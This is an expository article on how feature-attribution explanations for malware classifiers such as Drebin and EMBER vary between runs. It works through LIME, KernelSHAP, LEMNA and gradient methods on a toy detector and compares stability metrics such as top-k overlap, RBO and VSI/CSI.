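# Run-to-run instability of feature-attribution explanations in malware detectors and other security classifiers

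## Malware classifiers and feature attribution

A malware classifier is a machine-learning model that scores how likely a file is to be malicious. A feature-attribution method assigns each feature of the file a number for how much it contributed to that score. Several of these methods use random sampling, so they can return different numbers for the same file and model. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to detect malicious PDF documents from 135 features of document structure, such as the number of JavaScript markers. They then ran an attribution method called LEMNA twice on the same document. Some of the most relevant features in the first run had very little relevance in the second, and vice versa. An analyst investigating an alarm on that document would have seen different reasons for it depending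 on the run.

### From a file to a score

Most classifiers in this field work on a feature vector, a list of numbers that an extraction program computes from the file. For Android apps, later experiments on explanations mostly reuse the extraction method from *Drebin* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014). The program reads the app's manifest (the file in which an app declares what it needs) and its disassembled code, without running the app. It collects eight sets of strings, including requested permissions, calls to sensitive system functions (API calls), the system events the app listens for, and network addresses. Across about 129,000 apps, this gave roughly 545,000 different strings. Each string is one dimension of the vector, set to 1 if the app contains it and 0 if not, so nearly all the entries in an app's vector are 0.

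The original Drebin classifier is linear. Training gives every string $s$ a weight $w_s$, and the score of an app $x$ is the sum of the weights of the strings it contains:

$$f(x)=\sum_{s\in x} w_s$$

The app counts as malware if the sum exceeds a threshold $t$.

Windows executables take more work to represent as features, because many of their important properties are not yes-or-no. *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) provides a dataset of 1.1 million files and code that converts an executable into 2,351 numbers. Some are values from the file's headers, such as its size or the version of the linker that built it. Others measure how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs in the file, and how often byte values occur at different levels of local randomness, which tends to be high in compressed or encrypted regions. EMBER records only summaries of the text inside the file, such as the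 number of strings, their average length, and counts of web addresses and registry keys.

Imported functions are difficult to represent as features because a program can import any of a very large number of them. EMBER hashes each pair of library and function name into one of 1,024 bins, so several imports can share a bin. Attributing a classification to a bin therefore does not by itself identify a function, and the analyst has to look up which of the file's imports fall in that bin.

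The EMBER classifier is an ensemble of 100 decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it (gradient boosting). It outputs a score between 0 and 1, and Anderson and Roth found that with a threshold of 0.871 it detected about 93% of the malware in their test set, with a false alarm rate below 0.1%. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) extended the feature vector to 2,568 numbers, adding code-signing details and parser warnings among other things, and again trained boosted trees as the reference model. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) still uses a classifier trained on the 2018 edition of the data.

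*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Malware Analysis* (Manthena, Shajarian and colleagues, 2024) also describes dynamic detectors, which go beyond examining the file at rest by running the program in an isolated environment and recording its system calls and memory use. These detectors have the same explanation problem, but with different features.

### Why analysts want reasons

An analyst who sees a score of 0.93 knows to examine the file, but not which part of it. With the linear Drebin model, the analyst can find out simply by ranking the strings in the app by weight. Arp and colleagues averaged these contributions over all members of FakeInstaller, a malware family that secretly sends text messages to premium-rate numbers. The call `sendSMS` (1.12), the permission `SEND_SMS` (0.84) and the telephony hardware feature (0.57) ranked highest, which fits what the malware does.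 They hoped that users would check such a list against what they expect of the app, and that researchers would learn from it how a family works.

Neural networks and large tree ensembles offer no fixed list of feature effects, because the effect of one feature depends on the others. The demand for explanations is, if anything, higher for these models. *LEMNA* (Guo, Mu and colleagues, 2018) describes security practitioners as hesitant to adopt deep learning when they can neither follow a decision nor trace an error. *SoK* (Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues, 2022) notes that developers can also use explanations to check that a classifier relies on properties of malware and not on accidents of the training data. Warnecke and colleagues examined four security systems and found that features unrelated to security contributed strongly to the predictions in all of them.

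### Attribution vectors

An attribution method, or explainer, takes a model $f$ and an input $x$ with $d$ features and returns a vector

$$\phi(f,x)=(\phi_1,\dots,\phi_d)$$

The number $\phi_i$ is the attribution of feature $i$ for this prediction. A positive value means the feature pushed the score towards the class being explained, here "malicious", and a negative value means it pushed the score away. The magnitude is the strength of that push. Analysts usually sort the attributions and look at only the top ten or so.

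Many explainers aim for attributions that add up. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, define this class through a simple stand-in model,

$$g(z)=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i z_i$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent, and $\phi_0$ is the score with every feature absent. If the stand-in is right for the full input, the attributions sum to the difference between the file's score and that starting score.

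The methods are easier to compare on an invented detector with three yes-or-no features: the app has permission to send text messages ($p$), its code calls the function that sends them ($c$), and it contains a suspicious network address ($a$). Let the score be

$$f(p,c,a)=0.05+0.10\,p+0.60\,pc+0.20\,a$$

The call affects the score only when the app also has the permission, which is realistic because Android blocks the call without it. An app with all three features scores 0.95 and an app with none scores 0.05, so the explainer has 0.90 to divide among the features. The address clearly accounts for 0.20, but it is much less obvious how to split the 0.60 that the permission and the call add jointly.

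### LIME

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed LIME, a method that explains any classifier by fitting a simple model to the classifier's behaviour close to one input.

1. Make many perturbation samples, which are copies of the input with a random selection of its features switched off.
2. Query the classifier for the score of every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance from the original.
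4. Fit a linear model to the scores, counting errors on nearby copies more heavily, and report its coefficients as attributions.

In symbols, LIME looks for the linear function $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off. To keep the explanation short, Ribeiro and colleagues first select a fixed number of features with the lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. They then fit the final coefficients on those features alone.

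The kernel width $\sigma$ affects the attribution. In the toy detector, weighting all eight possible copies equally gives the call a coefficient of 0.30. As the kernel narrows, the fit comes to depend only on the full app and the copies with one feature missing, and the coefficient rises towards 0.60, the drop in score when only the call is removed. Both values correctly describe the detector, over neighbourhoods of different sizes around the app.

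### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its players. Here the features are the players and the score is the winnings. Imagine adding the features one at a time, in some order, and noting how much the score rises when feature $i$ arrives. The Shapley value of $i$ is the average rise over all possible orders. Written over the sets $S$ of features that may already be there, with $v(S)$ for the score when only the features in $S$ are present, it is

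$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of all $d$ features. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. For the call in the toy detector there are four such sets:

| Already present | Share of orders | Score without the call | Score with the call | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
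| nothing | 1/3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| permission | 1/6 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| address | 1/6 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| permission and address | 1/3 | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.60 |

The weighted sum for the call is $0.60/6+0.60/3=0.30$. The same calculation gives 0.40 for the permission and 0.20 for the address, and the three add up to the required 0.90. The calculation splits the joint effect of the permission and the call equally between them, and also credits the permission with the 0.10 it adds alone.

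Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that meet three conditions: they add up to the score, they give nothing to absent features, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. This is a strong argument for the formula, but it doesn't specify what "absent" means. One can set an absent feature to 0, or fill it in from background data, a collection of reference files, and average the scores. For a linear model with independent features, the second method gives the attribution $w_i\,(x_i-\mathbb{E}[x_i])$, where $\mathbb{E}[x_i]$ is the feature's average in the background data. If one background app in ten requested `SEND_SMS`, a weight of 0.84 would give an attribution of about 0.76 for an app that requests it and about −0.08 for one that does not.

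Cost is the other difficulty. The formula needs the score of every subset, and 135 PDF features have about $4\times10^{40}$ subsets. KernelSHAP, also due to Lundberg and Lee, replaces the sum with a regression like LIME's. It fits a linear model to the scores of perturbation samples, but weights a sample with $|z|$ features present by

$$\pi(z)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d-|z|)}$$

and not by distance. With 135 features, a sample that keeps a single feature gets a weight of 1/135, and so does one that drops a single feature. A sample that keeps 67 gets around $10^{-41}$. For the empty and the full sample the weight is infinite, which in practice means that the fit must match the model exactly at those two points. Over all possible samples this regression returns the Shapley values exactly. A real run uses only a small part of them and returns an estimate.

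### LEMNA

Guo and colleagues designed LEMNA for security models, and their complaint about LIME was that a single straight line fits badly where the classifier's behaviour bends close to the file. LEMNA generates perturbation samples in the same way but fits a mixture of $K$ linear models to them:

$$y=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\,(\beta_k\cdot x+\epsilon_k)$$

Each component has its own coefficients $\beta_k$, a share $\pi_k$ and a noise term $\epsilon_k$. The expectation–maximisation algorithm fits the components. It starts from a guess, assigns every sample to a component, re-estimates each component from its samples, and repeats until little changes. LEMNA then picks the component that best approximates the classifier near the input and reports its coefficients as the attributions. In the toy detector, one component could cover the copies with the permission, where the call adds 0.60, and another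 could cover the copies without it, where the call adds nothing. The full app belongs to the first group, so LEMNA would give the call an attribution of 0.60.

LEMNA also includes a constraint, the fused lasso, that limits how much the coefficients of neighbouring features may differ in total:

$$\sum_{j=2}^{d}|\beta_{kj}-\beta_{k(j-1)}|\le S$$

This constraint suits sequences such as machine code, where adjacent bytes form one instruction and an explanation should highlight them together. The order of the PDF features is arbitrary, so the constraint makes little sense for them. Guo and colleagues therefore set $S$ to $10^{-4}$ for machine code and to $10^{4}$ for PDF files, which effectively switches the constraint off for the PDFs. Their PDF explanations used 500 perturbation samples and six components.

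### Gradients, Integrated Gradients and LRP

Someone who has the network itself can calculate attributions from its parameters. The simplest way is to take the gradient,

$$\phi_i=\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

which measures how fast the score changes as feature $i$ changes slightly. For the full toy app the gradients are 0.70 for the permission, 0.60 for the call and 0.20 for the address. They sum to 1.50, well above the 0.90 to be explained, because the joint effect counts once for each of its two partners.

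Integrated Gradients repairs this. It starts from a baseline input $x'$, often all zeros, moves in a straight line to $x$, and accumulates the gradient on the way:

$$\phi_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Software approximates the integral with a fixed number of steps. Warnecke and colleagues used 64 steps for most of their systems. Along the line from zero, the call's gradient in the toy detector is $0.60\alpha$, which integrates to 0.30. The permission gets 0.40 and the address 0.20. These match the Shapley values, though the two methods do not agree in general.

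The choice of baseline matters as much as the definition of absence does for Shapley values. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show this with a product of two features, and their example applies directly here. If the baseline is an app that already has the permission, the permission gets nothing and the call gets the whole 0.60. They treat the two results as correct answers to different questions, which seems right, but an analyst can tell which question was answered only if the explanation includes the baseline.

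Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, needs no baseline of this kind. It begins with the score at the network's output and passes it backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the input features. The governing rule is that no relevance appears or disappears on the way:

$$\sum_{i} r_i^{l}=f(x)\qquad\text{for every layer } l$$

where $r_i^{l}$ is the relevance of unit $i$ in layer $l$. Each neuron hands its relevance down in proportion to what the units below contributed to it. If a neuron holds 0.9 and two inputs contributed 2 and 1 to its activation, they receive 0.6 and 0.3. The common variant ε-LRP adds a small constant to the denominator so that the division stays well behaved when the contributions nearly cancel, at the price of a slight leak in the total.

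### Black-box and white-box explainers

LIME, KernelSHAP and LEMNA are black-box explainers, which send inputs to the model and use only its outputs. Gradients, Integrated Gradients and LRP are white-box explainers, which use the model's parameters. Which kind someone can use depends mostly on their access to the model.

Warnecke and colleagues note that a stand-alone detection system often computes predictions and explanations in the same place, so a white-box explainer can access the network. The developer of a detector, or an analyst at the company that trained it, usually has this access. Guo and colleagues stress the opposite case, in which people work with a pre-trained model whose architecture, parameters or training data they do not have. Someone auditing a remote scanning service, or studying how to evade a commercial product, is normally limited to black-box explainers too. These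 explainers alter feature vectors, but a scanner usually accepts files, so an outsider still needs a way to submit vectors or build files that match them.

The type of model also limits the choice of explanation method. Gradients are useless for EMBER's boosted trees because the score is flat except where it jumps. KernelSHAP and LIME work on any model, and the model's owner can also use TreeSHAP, which uses the structure of the trees to compute exact Shapley values in reasonable time. All six methods work on a neural network that uses the Drebin features, such as the one Warnecke and colleagues tested. For such a network, the choice of method also determines whether the explanation depends on chance, since the three black-box explainers sample perturbations at random while the three white-box ones are deterministic.

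## What run-to-run instability is and how it is measured

With a sampling explainer, the attributions depend on the random draw as well as on the file. Let $\theta$ stand for an explainer's settings, such as the number of samples and the kernel width, and let $\omega$ stand for all the random draws it makes in one run, meaning one execution on one input. The attribution vector is then

$$\phi(f,x;\theta,\omega)$$

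Run-to-run instability is the variation in the attribution vector when the model $f$, the input $x$ and the settings $\theta$ stay fixed and only the explainer's random draws $\omega$ differ. A deterministic explainer such as Integrated Gradients has no $\omega$, so its instability is zero.

Warnecke and colleagues turn this into a yes-or-no test, calling an explainer stable if the fraction of top features shared by any two runs exceeds $1-\epsilon$ for some small threshold $\epsilon$. With a top-ten list, this fraction changes in steps of 0.1, so any $\epsilon$ up to 0.1 requires identical lists. In their experiments, they instead report the average fraction over pairs of runs.

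### Other reasons for explanations to differ

Two explanations can also differ because the model has changed. *Can We Trust Your Explanations?* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2020) tests five explainers on Android malware classifiers. The paper motivates its "stability" metric with a user who gets different explanations from several runs on the same input, but the metric measures agreement across retrained models. The models are random forests (collections of decision trees that vote) with 98, 99, 100 and 101 trees. If the explanations differ, the forests may be using different features. But the explainer also draws new samples for each forest unless its seed is fixed, so we can't tell from a low score whether the model or the sampling is responsible.

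Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, use two sets of reruns. The first varies the training seed and keeps the explainer's seed fixed, while the second varies the explainer's seed and keeps the trained model fixed. They call variation from either source "explanation multiplicity", but only the second set measures run-to-run instability.

Robustness concerns changes to the input. Warnecke and colleagues call an explainer robust if an attacker cannot alter the input so that the explanation no longer reflects the prediction. Fan and colleagues use the same word for a comparison between files. They take the average similarity of a file's explanation to those of files with the same predicted label and subtract its average similarity to those of all other files. Neither property implies run-to-run stability or follows from it. Gradient-based explainers return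 the same weights on every run, yet Warnecke and colleagues cite attacks that make many white-box explainers return an arbitrary explanation without changing the classification.

Different explainers can also give different attributions for the same prediction. For one app and one classifier, Fan and colleagues report that LIME gave the permission to read text messages a weight of 0.011, LEMNA gave it 0.255 and SHAP gave it −0.085. Some of this difference would remain even if every run repeated exactly, because the methods estimate different quantities (the call in the toy detector gets 0.30 or 0.60 depending on the method). But some of it may be noise within each method. Comparing single runs can't separate the two, so it helps to know how much each explainer's results vary between runs before drawing conclusions from differences between explainers.

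The terminology is inconsistent across papers. Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, use "stability" for variation between runs, as do Warnecke and colleagues. Yaacov, Blake and Chockler (2026), in *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions*, call the same property "consistency", which Fan and colleagues use for agreement between methods.

| What differs between the explanations | Terms in the literature |
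|---|---|
| Only the explainer's random draws | Stability (Warnecke and colleagues; Visani and colleagues), consistency (Yaacov and colleagues) |
| The trained model | Stability (Fan and colleagues), model-induced multiplicity (Hwang and colleagues) |
| The input | Robustness (Warnecke and colleagues; Fan and colleagues, with a different measure) |
| The explanation method | Consistency (Fan and colleagues), inter-method disagreement (Hwang and colleagues) |
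| The choice of background data | A different estimand, i.e. a different target quantity (Hwang and colleagues) |

### Fixed seeds and redrawn background data

A random seed is the number from which a program generates its random draws. Fixing the seed can make every run return the same weights, but it does not make the explainer stable under the definition above, because the seed belongs to $\omega$ and not to $\theta$. If the seed counted as a setting, every sampling explainer would be perfectly stable and the term would be useless. Comparing two runs with the same seed can therefore miss instability, since a colleague with another seed may still get a different top ten. The seed also may not control all the randomness. Hwang and colleagues report that when KernelSHAP samples only some of the possible feature subsets, its seed parameter does not control which ones.

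Background data is harder to classify because it can be either a setting or a random draw. In the linear detector, `SEND_SMS` has a weight of 0.84 and one app in ten requests it. If the explainer draws 100 new background apps on every run, typically between 7 and 13 of them will request the permission. The attribution for an app that requests it will then vary between about 0.78 and 0.73. This is run-to-run instability because the rule for choosing the background stays the same and only the draw changes.

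If the analyst switches to a background of only benign apps, one in fifty of which requests the permission, the attribution becomes 0.82. This difference comes from the changed setting rather than from random sampling. Increasing the sample size is one way to tell the two cases apart. With 10,000 background apps per run, repeated runs with the original background would all come out close to 0.76, but no sample size would close the gap between 0.76 and 0.82.

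Hwang and colleagues make the same distinction, treating random rows of training data as approximating one target and a summary of the data by cluster centres as defining another. They redraw 100 background examples each time they rerun the explainer. Because they could not fully control KernelSHAP's sampling of feature subsets, the variation they measure may come from both the background examples and the feature subsets. Both sources belong to $\omega$, so the result still counts as run-to-run instability, but the uncertainty about its source affects how one explains it.

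### Comparing top-k lists

The most common metrics compare the sets $T$ and $T'$ of the $k$ highest-ranked features in two runs. The top-k overlap is the share they have in common:

$$I=\frac{|T\cap T'|}{k}$$

Warnecke and colleagues use $k=10$ as the number of features an expert would typically examine, and $k=50$ for a detector that reads whole sequences of app instructions. The order of features within the list has no effect on $I$. The sign of an attribution may also have no effect. Hwang and colleagues rank features by absolute attribution, so a feature that pushes strongly towards "malicious" in one run and strongly away from it in the next counts as a match.

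The Dice coefficient allows lists of different lengths:

$$D=\frac{2\,|T\cap T'|}{|T|+|T'|}$$

Fan and colleagues needed this because two of their explainers return if-then rules, which vary in their number of features. If a rule with four features and a list of five have one feature in common, their score is $2/9$, or 0.22. When both lists have $k$ features, the denominator is $2k$ and $D=I$, so Dice and overlap scores are directly comparable.

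Jaccard similarity divides by the number of distinct features in the two lists together. Lists of length $k$ with overlap $I$ share $kI$ features and contain $2k-kI$ distinct ones, which gives

$$J=\frac{|T\cap T'|}{|T\cup T'|}=\frac{kI}{2k-kI}=\frac{I}{2-I}$$

Two top-ten lists with five features in common have an overlap of 0.50 but a Jaccard similarity of 0.33. This difference matters when comparing studies, especially as Hwang and colleagues report the distance $1-J$, which would be 0.67 here. Overlap can be converted to Jaccard similarity for a single pair of runs, but not for an average over several pairs. If one pair has an overlap of 0 and another has an overlap of 1, the average is 0.50 on both measures, whereas converting the average overlap would give a Jaccard similarity of 0.33.

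With more than two runs, researchers usually average over all pairs. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, prove a result that makes this average easier to interpret. Their subject is the choice of features for training a model, but a top-k list is also a subset of features, so the result carries over. If feature $i$ enters the top $k$ in a share $p_i$ of $M$ runs, the mean overlap is

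$$\bar I=1-\frac{1}{k}\cdot\frac{M}{M-1}\sum_{i=1}^{d}p_i(1-p_i)$$

Features that are always or never in the list add nothing to the sum, and those in the list half the time add the most. Suppose that over ten runs eight features always make the top ten, while four others each appear in five runs. The mean overlap is 0.89. The frequencies are more useful to an analyst than this average because they also identify the eight features that appear in every run.

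### Overlap by chance

Two lists chosen at random will share some features too. Fix one list of $k$ features out of $d$ and draw the other at random. Each feature in the fixed list has a probability of $k/d$ of appearing in the random one, so the expected number in common is $k\cdot k/d$. Dividing by $k$ gives an expected overlap of

$$\mathbb{E}[I]=\frac{k}{d}$$

Two top-ten lists drawn at random from the 135 PDF features have an expected overlap of 0.07. Warnecke and colleagues also explain a detector of vulnerable source code that reads 50 tokens at a time, for which the expected overlap is 0.20. The same measured overlap is therefore weaker evidence of agreement for the code detector than for the PDF detector.

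Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, derives the expected number in common from the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement, and proposes an index that corrects for it. In terms of the overlap, the index is

$$I_C=\frac{I-k/d}{1-k/d}$$

The chance-corrected overlap equals 1 for identical lists and averages 0 for random ones. A raw overlap of 0.45 becomes 0.41 after correction when there are 135 features and 0.31 when there are 50.

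The relevant $d$ is the number of features that could have entered the list, which may be far smaller than the length of the feature vector. An explainer that only switches features off cannot measure the effect of strings the app doesn't contain, so if an app contains 40 strings, the chance level for a top-ten list is 0.25. Counting all of Drebin's roughly 545,000 strings would put it near zero. I therefore think of $k/d$ with the full vector length as a lower bound on the chance level.

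Correction for chance is one of five properties that Nogueira and colleagues require of a stability measure. They found at least 15 measures in the literature, none of which had all five, and proposed one that does. They also warn that with so many options, researchers may come to favour whichever makes their method look most stable.

### Comparing whole rankings

Rank-biased overlap, or RBO, takes order into account and gives most weight to the top of the ranking. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, introduced it for lists such as search results. Let $A_\ell$ be the overlap of the top $\ell$ features. RBO averages it over all depths, with weights that shrink by a factor $p$ at each step:

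$$\mathrm{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{\ell=1}^{\infty}p^{\ell-1}A_\ell$$

A ranking of $d$ features ends at place $d$, where both lists contain every feature and $A_d=1$. Hwang and colleagues therefore stop the sum at $d$ and add $p^d$ for the remaining terms.

The parameter $p$ sets how much weight the top of the ranking gets. Hwang and colleagues set it to $1-1/d$, where $d$ is the number of features, which suits their datasets of 8 to 16 features. With 135 features, this choice would put only 7% of the weight on the first ten depths, so changes far down the ranking would outweigh changes in the part an analyst reads. Setting $p$ to 0.9 puts 65% of the weight on the first ten depths.

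Tied features can also distort these measures. LIME's lasso step leaves many features tied at zero, and software often orders them by their position in the vector. In *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, Corsi and Urbano (2024) show with search results that such a fixed rule inflates RBO, because tied items land in the same order in both rankings. Breaking ties at random adds noise instead. One of their remedies averages agreement over every possible order of the tied items. Fixed ordering can inflate simple overlap too. Warnecke and colleagues show a SHAP explanation of a benign app in which every weight is zero, and two such explanations, sorted by position, would get a perfect score.

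### Comparing the weights

The Euclidean distance compares the attributions themselves:

$$\lVert\phi-\phi'\rVert_2=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{d}(\phi_i-\phi'_i)^2}$$

It picks up changes in sign and size that a top-k list can hide. Its value depends on the scale of the score, so it is easier to read as a fraction of the vector's length, $\lVert\phi\rVert_2$. To find which features are responsible, Hwang and colleagues also compute each feature's mean absolute change over all pairs of runs.

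Distances and lists can give opposite impressions. Take a detector with four features and two runs:

| Feature | Run A | Run B | Difference | Rank in A | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.105 | 0.099 | −0.006 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.103 | 0.097 | −0.006 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.100 | 0.104 | +0.004 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.098 | 0.106 | +0.008 | 4 | 1 |

The distance is 0.012 and the length of the vector from run A is 0.203, so the explanation has moved by about 6%. Both vectors sum to 0.406, so both could be additive explanations of the same score. Yet run A ranks features 1 and 2 highest and run B ranks features 4 and 3 highest, so the top-2 overlap is 0, compared with an expected 0.50 for random lists. RBO with $p=0.75$ is 0.52, the lowest value it can take with four features.

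Both impressions are correct. An analyst who sees all the weights learns from both runs that the four features contribute about 0.10 each, but one who sees only the top two names gets contradictory reasons for the same alarm. Reporting only distances can therefore miss instability that matters to someone reading a ranked list, while reporting only overlaps can make a reshuffling of near-equal features look like a serious failure.

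### The LIME indices VSI and CSI

Visani and colleagues propose a pair of indices for LIME that keep the choice of features separate from their coefficients. The Variables Stability Index (VSI) compares the sets $F_1,\dots,F_m$ of $k$ features that LIME selects in $m$ runs:

$$\mathrm{VSI}=\frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{a<b}\frac{|F_a\cap F_b|}{k}$$

VSI is the mean top-k overlap, usually multiplied by 100, and has the same chance level. Visani and colleagues demonstrate it on a credit-scoring model with 20 features, of which LIME keeps 7, so random selection would score 35 out of 100. Yaacov and colleagues apply VSI over ten runs to sets of events that suffice to reproduce a prediction. These sets can vary in size, but the formula assumes a fixed $k$.

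The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) uses the fact that LIME's weights come from a regression, which also provides a variance for each coefficient $\beta$. The calculation goes as follows:

1. For every run that selects a feature, compute the 95% confidence interval $\beta\pm1.96\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\beta)}$.
2. Take all pairs of these intervals and find the share of pairs that overlap.
3. Average this share over the features.

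(The published condition for two intervals not to overlap has a union sign where, judging by the text, there should be an intersection sign.) Visani and colleagues considered testing directly whether two coefficients are equal, but decided against it because LIME's ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients towards zero, introduces a bias that depends on the samples drawn.

Overlapping intervals are a lenient standard. If both coefficients have the same standard error, they must differ by 3.92 standard errors before the intervals separate, while an ordinary 5% test of two independent, unbiased estimates needs only 2.77. A noisier regression can also raise CSI. If the coefficients in the four-feature example had standard errors of 0.002, the intervals for feature 4 would just fail to overlap and CSI would be 75. With the same coefficients but standard errors of 0.003, all four pairs would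 overlap and CSI would be 100. A feature selected in only one run forms no pair, so CSI is hard to interpret without VSI.

None of these metrics measures fidelity, which is whether an explanation reflects what the model uses. Fan and colleagues give the example of an image edge detector, which would produce the same "explanation" of a picture every time without using the classifier.

### How many runs a score needs

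A stability score is an estimate from a limited number of runs, which Nogueira and colleagues say authors rarely acknowledge. Warnecke and colleagues used three runs per input, which gives three pairs to compare. Hwang and colleagues used five runs, which gives ten pairs, and Visani and colleagues used ten, which gives 45. Because the pairs share runs, 45 pairs provide less information than 45 independent comparisons.

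Averaging over many files makes up for having few runs per file if the goal is to describe an explainer's typical behaviour on a detector. The average is much less informative about any single file, since it can come from moderate instability everywhere or from a mixture of very stable and very unstable explanations. An analyst investigating one alarm has to repeat the runs on that file.

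## Why the same explainer gives different weights

LIME, KernelSHAP and LEMNA estimate attributions from a random selection of altered inputs, so their results carry sampling error, much like an opinion poll. The simplest case is a Shapley value. Suppose a program draws $m$ random orders of the features, notes how much the score rises when feature $i$ arrives in each order, and averages the rises. If the rises have standard deviation $s$, the average has a standard error of

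$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat\phi_i)=\frac{s}{\sqrt m}$$

If a single draw has a standard deviation of $s=0.05$, the standard error is 0.005 with 100 draws and 0.001 with 2,500, so five times the precision takes 25 times the computation. Because both runs in a comparison have this error, the standard error of the difference between them is $\sqrt2$ times as large, or about 0.007 with 100 draws.

The size of $s$ depends on the detector. In the toy detector, adding the call raises the score by 0.60 if the permission is already present and by nothing otherwise, and each case occurs in half of the orders. The mean rise and $s$ are both 0.30, so sampling 100 orders gives a standard error of 0.03, a tenth of the attribution. The address raises the score by 0.20 in every order, so a single order gives its exact attribution. Only features whose effects depend on other features have this kind of sampling error.

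### Coalitions and background data in KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP's regression uses a random draw of coalitions, the sets of features that stay present in a sample. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, analyse a version that draws $n$ coalitions independently, each with a probability proportional to its kernel weight. Let $z$ be the vector of zeros and ones that marks a coalition and $v(z)$ its score, with $v(\mathbf 0)$ and $v(\mathbf 1)$ for the empty and the full coalition. The regression needs only two averages over the draw:

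$$\hat A=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n} z_jz_j^{\top},\qquad \hat b=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n} z_j\bigl(v(z_j)-v(\mathbf 0)\bigr)$$

The matrix $\hat A$ holds the share of coalitions in which each pair of features appears together, and $\hat b$ reflects how high the score was when each feature was present. The attributions are then

$$\hat\phi=\hat A^{-1}\left(\hat b-\mathbf 1\,\frac{\mathbf 1^{\top}\hat A^{-1}\hat b-v(\mathbf 1)+v(\mathbf 0)}{\mathbf 1^{\top}\hat A^{-1}\mathbf 1}\right)$$

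where the fraction makes them add up to the required total. A second run draws other coalitions, which changes both averages and therefore the attributions.

With the 135 PDF features, about 18% of the sampled coalitions should keep or drop exactly one feature. In a run with 1,000 coalitions, around 92 should drop a single feature. Some features come up more than once, so only about half of the 135 are ever removed on their own, and which half changes from run to run.

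Covert and Lee could not derive the variance of this estimator, because $\hat A$ and $\hat b$ come from the same draw and interact. They built a second version that replaces $\hat A$ with its exact expected value, which is easy to compute, so that only $\hat b$ is random. They proved that the variance of this version falls in proportion to $1/n$. To test the original, they explained one prediction from a census income dataset 250 times and found that nearly all of the error was variance rather than bias. Variance multiplied by $n$ stayed constant as $n$ grew, so the $1/n$ rule seems to hold for the original as well, though this has not been proved.

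The original version was far less noisy than the one with the cleaner theory, which needed between 24 and about 1,270 times as many samples to reach the same accuracy across four datasets. The algebra suggests this is because the randomness in the original's two averages can cancel. If the score is a plain sum of feature effects, then $\hat b=\hat A\phi$ for every draw, and the regression returns the exact attributions as soon as it has enough coalitions to determine them. Coalition sampling would therefore add no noise for the linear Drebin classifier, but for a neural network it adds noise to the extent that features interact.

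The background data brings its own sampling error. Shapley values are linear in the scores, so with $K$ background rows $b^{(1)},\dots,b^{(K)}$ the attribution is the mean of those that each row would give alone:

$$\hat\phi_i=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\phi_i\bigl(x;b^{(k)}\bigr)$$

This is again an average of random draws, so its standard error is $s/\sqrt K$, where $s$ is now the spread between rows. In the earlier `SEND_SMS` example, $s$ is 0.25, so a background of $K = 100$ apps gives a standard error of 0.025.

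Drawing more coalitions does not reduce the error from the background rows, because every coalition in a run uses the same rows. If the coalitions contribute an error of 0.005 and the background 0.025, the total is 0.0255, and using 25 times as many coalitions lowers it only to 0.0250.

Hwang and colleagues ran experiments that partly separate the effects of background rows and coalition sampling. They gave KernelSHAP up to 1,024 coalitions, enough to cover every subset of ten features. Three of their four datasets have ten features or fewer, so variation between runs on the same model should come only from the background rows. The fourth has 16 features, and therefore 65,536 subsets, so coalition sampling also adds noise.

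### Perturbation samples in LIME

*OptiLIME* (2020) identifies the random draw of perturbation samples as the major source of LIME's instability. In the toy detector, the effect of that draw is easy to calculate. Let every copy keep each feature with probability one half, and weight all copies equally. The best straight-line fit misses every score by 0.15 in one direction or the other, because a line cannot represent the joint effect of the permission and the call. An on/off feature has a standard deviation of 0.5, so each coefficient has a standard error of about

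$$\frac{0.15}{0.5\sqrt n}=\frac{0.30}{\sqrt n}$$

or 0.013 with 500 samples. This applies to the address too, although its effect is exactly 0.20 in every copy. In a finite sample, the address will be slightly more common among the copies whose scores lie above the line, or slightly less common, and the regression credits it with part of the difference. In a regression, then, an interaction between two features makes the weights of all the others noisy as well.

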